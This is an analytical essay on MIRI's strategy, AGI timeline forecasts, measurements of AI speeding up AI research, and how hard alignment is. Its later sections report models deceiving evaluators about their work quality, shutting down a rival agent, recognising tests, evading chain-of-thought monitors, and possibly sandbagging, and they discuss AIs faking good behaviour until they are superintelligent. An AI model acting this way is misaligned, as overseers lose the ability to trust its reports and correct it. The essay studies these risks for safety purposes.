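For the next few years the research went fairly well by MIRI's own standards. Soares had named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. MIRI's Scott Garrabrant then developed "logical induction", a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. This showed that a handful of people could produce new mathematics, and in October 2016 Soares counted it as serious progress on two of the five problems, and maybe three.

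Whether the mathematics would help anyone build a safe AI was a separate question. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which aims at a complete and principled account of how an AI should reason and make decisions. As he understood it, the basic case for this research was that people who lack such an account will make many mistakes, and that even small mistakes in a very powerful AI could be catastrophic. He and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case and had not found one that persuaded them.

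Dewey put the chance that this kind of theory would apply to early advanced AI at roughly 25%. He could find no example of anyone using a complete theory of this sort to design or fix a real AI system. Few AI researchers supported the work, and those who didn't included some he considered very thoughtful about the risks. Given these doubts, he thought there was about a 20% chance that the research would significantly help developers build safe AI if it reached maturity and people did little other safety work.

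He was also about 75% confident that other safety research was more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. If that training succeeded, MIRI's theory would add little. Allowing for this brought his credence down to about 10%.

Dewey's 10% is the chance that MIRI's research would "significantly help" if it reached maturity. It is not MIRI's chance of success, because the research may not reach maturity and significant help is far short of averting a catastrophe. If MIRI had a 20% chance of finishing the theory in time, the chance of significant help would be 2%.

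Soares replied that MIRI did not expect every small bug to be fatal. He thought a careful team would most likely fail because it couldn't build AGI, or because it could see that its system was unsafe and didn't know how to fix it. He compared the mistakes that worried him to a minor decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language handles text, which still causes security flaws. A good theory would help people avoid many such mistakes at once.

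Dewey still thought MIRI's researchers had a good record, and that it would be wrong to give their views only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his. He also believed their work on decision theory was a significant advance, though few professional philosophers had taken it up, so he knew that experts' indifference could be misleading. Because almost nobody else would fund the research, he wanted some of it to continue at about its existing scale. Meanwhile, other academics had started publishing on how AI can learn human values and accept correction. These were also MIRI's topics, and were much closer to what Steinhardt had recommended in 2013.

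### The programme that "largely failed"

By then MIRI's aim was already becoming more modest. It now hoped that somebody would build a "minimal" AI, just capable enough to end the immediate danger, rather than one that would act on humanity's deepest values for ever. This partly answered Wei Dai, because a limited AI would permanently settle fewer philosophical questions. But he has suggested that the newer plan may have been seriously wrong too.

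In 2017 MIRI also began a new line of research, with software engineers as well as mathematicians. It was looking for a foundation for AI that people could understand and align from the beginning, to replace the methods that train neural networks by gradually adjusting them. From 2018 it kept most results private by default, partly because they might help others build more powerful AI. The new research was a much larger effort than the workshops of 2013. By early 2020 MIRI expected to have about 20 researchers, and it spent a little over $7.4 million that year.

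In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. The project was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) told supporters that the institute was looking for new approaches with a better chance of success.

Alongside the new project, MIRI continued the mathematical research Hurford had asked about in 2013, and in 2020 it was still publishing ideas about how to model an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The new project, which failed, was MIRI's attempt to turn a deeper understanding of AI into a working alternative.

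Soares could not say whether the research failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Poor execution would be weak evidence about other teams' chances, a flawed theory would mostly count against people who shared it, and a subject that was too hard would be bad news for the whole field. Most of the work was private, so outsiders can't judge which it was. After the failure, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about nearly every other approach they had seen.

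Wei Dai's worst fear, that MIRI would wrongly convince itself it had a safe design, did not come true. MIRI stopped when the work was going badly, much as Shulman had said a small team could. But it stopped because progress was slow, and it never reached the situation Wei Dai had worried about, in which a team has a finished design that looks right.

### From research to a treaty

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better. MIRI would continue its research, but doubted that the research could succeed in time unless political action delayed such AI. The new priorities reversed MIRI's 2013 decision to cut back public outreach and concentrate on mathematics. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and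 Strategy Update* welcomed the change but wondered whether people hired for their technical skill could do such different work.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument to the general public in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A shorter introduction, MIRI's *The Problem*, puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively and soon. It argues that developers "grow" modern AI through training rather than designing its goals, and that they would have to get superintelligence right on the first attempt that mattered. MIRI thinks safe superintelligence is possible in principle, but calls it a long-term hope.

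The treaty was still MIRI's main proposal in 2026. That May, Clearer Thinking interviewed Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, for *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). The episode's introduction lists the tools such an agreement might use: controls on computing power, tracking of AI chips, limits on the size of training runs, inspections, and a deal between the United States and China. Bourgon still thought a superintelligence people could steer would be enormously good for humanity.

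### What MIRI changed its mind about

Most of Shulman's questions from 2013 now have a second answer from MIRI:

| Question | Around 2013 | From 2020 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is AGI? | Yudkowsky spoke of projects 30 years away | Superhuman AI could come within a year or two, and two decades would be a mild surprise |
| How hard is Friendly AI? | Very hard, but worth a direct attempt | Almost hopeless within a decade by current methods |
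| How competent are AI developers? | Far too careless | Still not serious enough |
| How competent are governments? | Unlikely to understand the danger | Able to prevent catastrophe if they act |
| How productive is a small MIRI team? | Able to make real progress on the central problem | Too slow |
| How productive is the rest of the world? | Almost nobody is trying | Many are trying, mostly in ways unlikely to work |
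| How will people react? | Hard to rally behind safety | Persuading them is the main task |

MIRI still had a low opinion of developers and of other people's research, and it now had a lower opinion of its own research too. Its most surprising change was about governments. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought politicians could understand the danger from asteroids, climate change and perhaps engineered diseases, but not from AI. The change doesn't mean MIRI became much more optimistic about governments, since a poor chance can still be the best one left. But its plan now depends on other people doing something very difficult, which Yudkowsky's old rule against relying on somebody else's miracle was meant to rule out.

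These revisions change the estimate by very different amounts. The invented supporter from earlier gave MIRI a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe. If she raises the chance of catastrophe without MIRI's work from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers the team's chance of solving the problem from 0.3 to 0.05, her estimate drops to 1.9%. The greater danger makes success more valuable, but not by nearly enough to offset the team's loss of confidence in its method.

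### How much the failure proves

One failure is weak evidence against a 10% estimate, so it doesn't show that "medium" was absurd. Suppose that in 2013 you were undecided between a supporter who gave the project a 10% chance of success and a sceptic who gave it 1%. The supporter gave failure a 90% chance and the sceptic gave it 99%, so after the failure you should still give the supporter about a 48% chance of being right. The odds would reach ten to one against the supporter only after about 24 independent failures of projects they both rated the same way as this one. If the supporter had said 50%, a single failure would have lowered your confidence in them to 34%.

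The specific predictions from October 2013 are more useful, because each side could have been wrong about them. Steinhardt and Amodei thought an AI that answers questions in ordinary language was fairly plausible, while Yudkowsky thought it would be really hard. Chatbots have since shown that Steinhardt and Amodei were right, though companies are now training the same systems to pursue long-term goals, as Yudkowsky feared. Yudkowsky also remarked that neural networks had "lost". Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around", and they became the basis of modern AI.

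Yudkowsky did better on the question that Amodei had called the linchpin, predicting that developers would make AI work first and try to understand it second. MIRI quotes researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who said in 2024 that nobody really understood how neural networks work. There has been progress since. The host of Clearer Thinking described how researchers found activity corresponding to anger and disgust inside AI models, and changed the models' behaviour by altering that activity. This is still far from reading an AI's plans. Steinhardt expected AI below human level to have little effect on the development of later AI, which looks doubtful now that Christiano thinks AI research could be fully automated within months or years.

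So the critics were mostly right about what kind of AI was coming, and Yudkowsky was right that it would be hard to understand. Muehlhauser had also expected the first AGI to be a jumble of machine learning, so MIRI was not simply surprised by neural networks. It had hoped somebody could build a safer kind of AI in time, but it did not find one. Once the industry had committed to neural networks, even a good alternative would have had to catch up, which made that hope much less likely to matter.

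MIRI may have done rather well on the loosest definition of success. Dewey credited it with playing an important part in publicising the alignment problem, which it was discussing in depth by 2001, when very few others were paying attention. Stuart Russell later made the problem a central theme of his work. It is hard to know how much later this would have happened without MIRI, but a couple of years would be enough to count as success on Kawoomba's definition.

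## How hard AGI is, and whether its approach can be seen

MIRI gave up its main research project in 2020 partly because its leaders thought AGI might arrive before they could finish. The difficulty of AGI, the first item on Shulman's list, covers three separate questions: how long AGI will take, how suddenly it will come, and whether anyone will recognise that it is close.

People tend to treat how hard AGI is and whether its approach can be seen as one question. In 2013 Yudkowsky talked about projects 30 years away and still expected the final stage to be very fast. Christiano expected both a long wait and gradual progress. In 2022 he published the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and a commenter there suspected that people treated slow arrival and smooth progress as one opinion only because Christiano seemed to hold both. Gradual progress can also go unseen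 if it happens inside a company that doesn't publish it.

### Why an earlier date can help or hurt

A safety programme needs AGI to arrive after the team finishes but before other people would have solved the problem anyway. The table gives invented figures for a small team that starts today.

| AGI arrives in | Team solves the problem in time | Catastrophe without the team's solution | Team averts a catastrophe |
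|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| 20 years | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| 40 years | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |

If AGI is 20 years away instead of 40, the team's impact more than triples, because other people have less time to solve the problem. If it is only 10 years away, the impact falls by half from there, because the team runs out of time too. The danger to the world rises both times. Someone who thinks the three dates are equally likely should answer 5.3%, the average of the last column. Using the average date, about 23 years away, would give about 9%.

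The speed of the transition to superintelligence affects how much safety work people can do during it. If AI takes several years to go from useful assistant to superintelligence, researchers can study dangerous systems while they are still weak, and somebody may be able to spare the month that Shulman's plan for AI labour requires. If it takes a few weeks, people will have to rely on safety work they finished beforehand. That makes early research more valuable, but it also leaves the builders of AGI very little time to adopt somebody else's design.

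A clear warning mostly lowers a small team's impact, because it brings in other people to work on the problem. Suppose that in the 20-year case a warning cuts the chance of catastrophe without the team from 60% to 40%. The world is then much safer, but the team's impact falls from 9% to 6%.

### Forecasts up to 2013

Yudkowsky's early timelines for AI and nanotechnology were too short. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Shulman's list of Yudkowsky's past projects included an attempt to create AI, though not Friendly AI, "before nanowars in 2015". By 2015, molecular nanotechnology had caused no wars and nobody had built AGI.

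By 2013 the errors were mostly in the other direction, with experts placing AI too far in the future. Muehlhauser and a colleague met the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng in November 2012, and Ng seemed to think AI was almost certainly a century or more away. By May 2013, after a few months of running neural networks on Google's servers, Ng told an interviewer that it would take decades but that there was hope. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Ng might have been exaggerating his optimism for Google's sake. If the change was sincere, one of the best-informed people in the field shortened his forecast by most of a century in six months, mainly because he had used better equipment.

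Shulman said he would be surprised to see AGI within 20 years. That period ends in 2033, so his forecast can't be scored yet, but most of the forecasts described below put AGI about five years before then. He also cited a survey of the hundred most-cited authors in AI, about a third of whom had replied, and said their typical answers supported the view that AGI could be a serious risk within a century. That forecast is very hard to get wrong, and it gave donors little help in deciding whether to give now or in ten years.

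Muehlhauser was more worried about whether anyone would see AI coming. He set out the case that people would, and credited its structure to Shulman. The argument was that new ideas in AI usually need years of small adjustments before they work well, that performance in vision, speech and games had mostly improved along smooth curves, and that people could chart how far AI was helping to improve itself. He was not very comforted by this, and thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI would arrive with no visible signals.

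There have been many signals since, and AI companies now publish charts of exactly the kind he described. This counts only slightly against him, because he thought signals were more likely than not. Someone who had been certain of them would have earned about 1.1 times as much credit.

### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky thought signals would not be enough. His 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for AGI*, starts with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. People in a group look to one another to decide whether something is an emergency, while all trying to look calm themselves.

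Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weak evidence of fire but is useful because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He argued that no event would do this for AGI, because experts judge how far off a technology is by how hard the work feels with their current tools, and it can keep feeling hard until shortly before they succeed. Wilbur Wright, for example, told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, only two years before the brothers flew.

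Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, replied in 2021 that the essay overstates how much alarms matter. People often ignore real fire alarms, and they often act without one as ambiguous evidence builds up. She also thought people could address the embarrassment that stops a group from reacting, instead of waiting for an alarm strong enough to overcome it.

Ng's change of mind closely fits Yudkowsky's account of experts, since his forecast changed with the tools he was using. But it also fits Grace's point, because he changed his forecast without any alarm to prompt him. Yudkowsky and Grace disagree less about the evidence than about how a group of people will respond to it. For an estimate of success, Yudkowsky's view implies that mobilisation will come late or not at all, which makes early work by a small team matter more. On Grace's view, people who are worried now can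 make mobilisation happen sooner.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued for years about how AI would progress, but they put numbers on very little of their disagreement. In November 2021, they did give probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. The Olympiad is a contest for school students with six hard problems. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits. Christiano said less than 8% and Yudkowsky said more than 16%.

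Yudkowsky had first spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, an easier condition to meet than winning a medal in July. But Christiano explained in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the question, that his 8% referred to an AI built before the contest. He had also given less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem. He counted problem six as the hardest, or problem three if six was geometry, or if six was algebra and three was combinatorics.

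In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google both reached the gold standard, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Each solved five problems and failed on the sixth, which was that year's hardest under his rule, so the outcome he had given a 4% chance did not happen. A year earlier a Google system had solved problem six and reached silver standard, but the hardest problem under the rule that year was problem three, which the system did not solve.

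Christiano had said in advance how much credit the winner should get. Yudkowsky had thought it twice as likely as Christiano did that an AI would win gold, so if this were the only evidence, somebody who trusted them equally beforehand should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano would have gained only about a tenth if no AI had won gold, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano later added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so it would also be reasonable to update much less.

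Neither of them did especially well. Soon after the post appeared, one trader reported betting the prediction market down from 58% to 40%. Even 40% was two and a half times Yudkowsky's probability and five times Christiano's. Christiano acknowledged that most people working in deep learning would probably have given a probability above 16%, though he guessed that most academics in AI were on his side.

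He also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that an early gold would suggest that progress depends more on where people choose to put their engineering effort than on slow, smooth improvement from larger models. If so, a field can look stuck until somebody decides to work on it.

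But he did not think the bet tested his main belief, that progress is continuous in areas where many people are already competing. Few people had been working on automated proof and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, so his theory allows for a surprise there. The medal is therefore good evidence that his AI timelines were too long, but only modest evidence that he was wrong about how smooth progress would be. By September 2026, he thought that full automation of AI research might be months away, a much bigger change in his timelines than the medal alone would have caused.

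Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed a great deal but found surprisingly little to bet on. Yudkowsky offered predictions that he thought fit Christiano's view better than his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single model, and the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano rejected the first two but was happy to bet on fast growth. That bet was hard to arrange because Yudkowsky would win only when the world was about to end, which made it difficult to pay him.

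Christiano and Yudkowsky also reasoned differently. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a public discussion of their exchanges, Christiano said he pictured a wide range of futures and answered questions with probabilities. Yudkowsky believed in a few strong regularities that should hold in nearly all of them. When somebody described a hopeful future, Yudkowsky thought it violated one of those regularities, while the other person saw it as one scenario among many, unlikely only in its details. Another participant, Rohin Shah, could not see why anyone should reason from a "mainline", a single future that stands for the rest. One defence was that describing a single future in full is a good way to check whether its hopeful parts can all be true together. That may be true, but the method produces few predictions that people can bet on.

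### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

By late 2026, most forecasters were watching how much AI helps to build better AI. This bears on all three questions, because an AI that speeds up research brings AGI closer, makes the last stage more sudden, and may do both where outsiders can't see it.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which published its findings on 5 November after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

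OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published their own figures. The comparison is rough, because each company uses a different index and a different baseline:

| Company | Pace of improvement | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.9 times | Its own pace before October 2025 |
| OpenAI | 1.2 times | An outside estimate for leading models since late 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.3 times, not statistically significant | Its own pace before April 2026 |

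OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code that serves models to users. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes that part of the rise may reflect changes in what people chose to delegate. Researchers still credited people with most of the central ideas in the latest models, though some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with an agent. OpenAI's index of leading models was rising by 16.4 points a year, compared with the outside estimate of 14.

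Google DeepMind's October safety report, which drew on a survey of 12 senior staff, found no significant overall speed-up. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes, according to another Russian report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The data cannot distinguish a 30% speed-up from none, so the finding does not show that there was none. Six weeks later the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited its faster progress to advances in self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Things may have changed in those six weeks, but a company also has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and confident in an interview about its rivals.

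Productivity gains for individual researchers are a poor measure of gains for a whole company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, and that METR considered this very weak evidence. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes only about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the job would go only 2.2 times as fast. OpenAI expects a similar limit. In its September report, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), it warned that tasks that are hard to automate could take up a growing share of researchers' time, and that computing power could also become scarcer.

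### Who can see the signs

Outsiders had little chance of spotting Anthropic's acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The change becomes clear only when the data include the company's unreleased models. METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

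Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying that full details would show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, and it means developers have more reason to hide evidence of an approaching intelligence explosion when that evidence is better.

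Anthropic had already promised extra security and monitoring by the time AI doubled the pace of the company's research progress, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026). In August it said that its models had not reached that threshold. Three months later, METR's central estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, but METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the usual pace. That range is too wide to show whether the threshold had been crossed, which makes the threshold a poor warning.

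Public tests have a different weakness, which is that their results depend heavily on the type of task. Forecasters often track an AI's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the AI completes half the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that this horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's standard set, when its author had expected a factor of four. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, the horizon was two or three times shorter than on the standard set. The same model's horizon can therefore be 40 to 60 times longer on one kind of work than on another, and METR's estimate for Anthropic also rests on tasks that are easy to check.

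### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has changed its mind in public more often than most. Its milestones differ, but the swings are clear:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI writes code with full autonomy | 2027 |
| Around January 2026 | The same | Early 2030s |
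| April 2026 | A company would sooner lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

The delay announced around January followed what seemed to be slower progress. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) quotes another risk expert, Malcolm Murray, who said that many people had lengthened their forecasts as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. By April, Kokotajlo had brought his date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August the group's forecasts barely moved, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, because nobody knew how long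 a task an AI would have to complete to count as a fully automated coder, or whether any finite length would be enough.

After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI by itself was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4%. All of them now expect AI to replace the best AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

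They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, extending the reported gains in staff productivity gives mid-2028, and keeping only those runs of their full model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic, and several depend directly on METR's estimate or on the staff polls that METR distrusted. If Anthropic's true acceleration is nearer 1.3 than 2, several of the dates will move later together. Still, a model that gave a probability of less than 4% to what METR found was probably forecasting progress that was too slow, and the group was right to change it quickly.

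This episode gives Grace some support, because one technical report with half its evidence missing was enough to shift experienced forecasters' estimates by a year or more. But those forecasters were already watching closely, and Yudkowsky's claim was about everybody else. Whether governments and companies will respond well is a separate question.

### If organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that people can tell from dates like these when the world will change. They accept that AI is transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. A hospital or a court has to test a new system, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a better model doesn't speed up all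 of that. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call society's resilience the most neglected.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the case at greater length in 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*. They treated inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting those applications as separate processes, and expected the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They also considered the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. The 2026 essay discusses self-improving AI more fully but makes the same argument about adoption.

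The two camps therefore look for different signs. The AI Futures Project watches how much AI speeds up AI research, and would presumably moderate its position if the speed-up faded. OpenAI accepts similar signs, such as the share of research tasks that agents finish unaided, and wants a law requiring every laboratory to report them. Kapoor and colleagues also want evidence on self-improvement, but they want evidence on how quickly organisations adopt AI and what slows them down as well. If adoption by organisations determines how fast society changes, another record on a coding benchmark is weak evidence about how soon that change will come.

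Both camps could be right, because they are mostly forecasting different things. AI research might be fully automated in 2028 while most hospitals still work much as they do now. For a safety programme, the source of the danger then matters most. Slow adoption gives researchers years to learn from accidents if the danger comes from careless use across the economy, but it gives them no extra time if the danger comes from a system improving itself inside one company.

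## How hard it is to make advanced AI safe

How much time researchers need depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, the second question on Shulman's list. People who take the danger equally seriously give very different answers. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks great to anyone who thinks the problem is difficult but within reach of its methods, because solving it would then mainly take competence and people who care. If the problem is much harder than that, he thinks things "look rather grim for everyone".

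Several narrower disagreements underlie this split, and people often treat them as one. Making AI safe could be an ordinary engineering problem and still end in disaster if the engineers get only one attempt, or it could be a deeply philosophical problem that turns out fine because early AI systems are good at philosophy.

### Philosophy or engineering

In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Wei Dai told Shulman that making a superintelligence safe amounts to solving philosophy, or at least metaphilosophy, which asks what people are doing when they solve a philosophical problem. Engineers can improve an aircraft's flight control a little every year because they can see when it works badly, but nobody can test a theory of consciousness or rational choice that way.

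Shulman's best reply was that the first AIs need not share all of humanity's values. Their makers could "domesticate" them, for example by building AIs that care only about the near future, are easily satisfied, or depend on cryptographic rewards that only their creators can provide. Such an AI would have little to gain from seizing power. People could then use it for technical projects that help solve the remaining problems, such as software that detects and blocks bad behaviour, a working brain emulation, or AIs that are better at philosophy.

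Another commenter observed that not knowing what society should become in the long run is fairly tolerable until some change threatens to lock in one answer. This seems to me the most useful point in the exchange because it shifts the question from the nature of the problem to its timing. Developers can put off deciding what society should become as long as their AIs make no irreversible choices on humanity's behalf. Shulman's plan depends on developers being able to keep doing so, and Wei Dai doubted that they could.

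By 2022, Yudkowsky's position had moved some way from Wei Dai's. In his list of dangers, which Christiano answered that year, Yudkowsky asked for much less than a machine with humane values. He would accept an AI that could carry out one enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He saw no hope of succeeding on the first try at building an AI that wants what humanity really wants. He thought building one that lets people correct it was slightly more feasible, but still likely to fail.

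He also wrote that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He drew a comparison with neural networks, most of which for decades passed their signals through a delicate curve called a sigmoid. Researchers eventually found that a much simpler rule, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, works far better. He suspected that safety depends on ideas that are similarly simple and robust once somebody finds them, and that nobody would find them in time.

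On that account, the missing knowledge is closer to engineering than to philosophy. Yudkowsky and Wei Dai were both very pessimistic, but learning that AIs had excellent philosophical judgement would address much of Wei Dai's worry and little of Yudkowsky's.

### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky's central argument in 2022 was that people can't rely on trial and error to make advanced AI safe, although that is how they normally solve hard problems. They can learn from failures with weak AI systems because everyone survives those failures. But at some level of ability, such as when an AI can get dangerous technology built by paying strangers over the internet, a misaligned system would kill everyone, so nobody could find out what went wrong and try again.

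The chance of success depends heavily on how many attempts the field gets. If each design has an independent 10% chance of working, a field that can make 20 attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success, but only a 10% chance if the first failure is fatal. Yudkowsky also expected a deadline, because he thought five more developers would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first developer gaining that ability.

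He argued that developers can't avoid the problem by building only weak systems. A sponge is perfectly safe, he wrote, but owning one doesn't stop a careless rival from building a dangerous system six months later. He thought safety required a "pivotal act" that would stop such rivals, and that no AI weak enough to be harmless could perform one.

Shulman hoped to avoid a single large leap by using each AI to help supervise a slightly more capable one, and Christiano also expected people to learn most of what they needed before the critical attempt. So the dispute is largely about how many problems stay hidden until then. Suppose there are ten serious problems, and people have an 80% chance of solving each one they first face in the critical attempt. If nine of the ten show up earlier in harmless form and people solve them, the critical attempt has an 80% chance of going well. If only five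 show up earlier, the chance is 33%.

Yudkowsky offered a rough guess at that number. It seemed to him that AIs would first pretend to be better behaved than they are, to fool their developers, when they reach superintelligence. If that problem is typical in its timing, about half of the others will first appear even later.

Milder forms of this deception have since appeared in systems that can't yet kill everyone. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, misled evaluators about the quality of its work in tests that Anthropic designed to bring out bad behaviour, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In another test, where several AI agents competed in a shared workspace, Mythos 5 shut down a rival. These cases somewhat favour Shulman's side, since researchers can study this sort of deception while it is survivable. But they don't show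 how many problems will come later. Researchers can also try to provoke the later problems early, but Yudkowsky pointed out that they would first have to foresee all of them.

### Whether safety carries over to stronger systems

Even after people fix a safety problem, it may come back. Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution, which in effect trained people only to leave descendants. This seemed to work for most of history. Then people quickly acquired a great deal of technology, including contraception, and their abilities carried over to the new conditions while the original "goal" did not. He expected AI to follow the same pattern, with many safety measures failing at about the same time after a rapid gain in ability.

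He acknowledged that this is the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence. The comparison is also imperfect, because evolution could not inspect a human mind or change its methods in response to warning signs. Developers can do both, as Shulman had stressed, although they can interpret only fragments of what goes on inside a model.

OpenAI has some evidence on a smaller version of this question, which is whether behaviour in tests carries over to real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that reason a lot about how somebody might be testing them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although OpenAI had expected them to behave better in tests. The models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them.

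That result is encouraging, but it concerns the same model in two settings. Carrying it over from today's model to a much more capable successor is harder, and OpenAI warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra already showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

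A model that recognises a test can also do worse on purpose. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic worries models might "sandbag", or hide dangerous abilities, because they dislike the task or want less monitoring.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic believes this partly because of its experience with earlier models, so its case depends partly on the assumption that Yudkowsky rejects. If such a misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would limit the harm.

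Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

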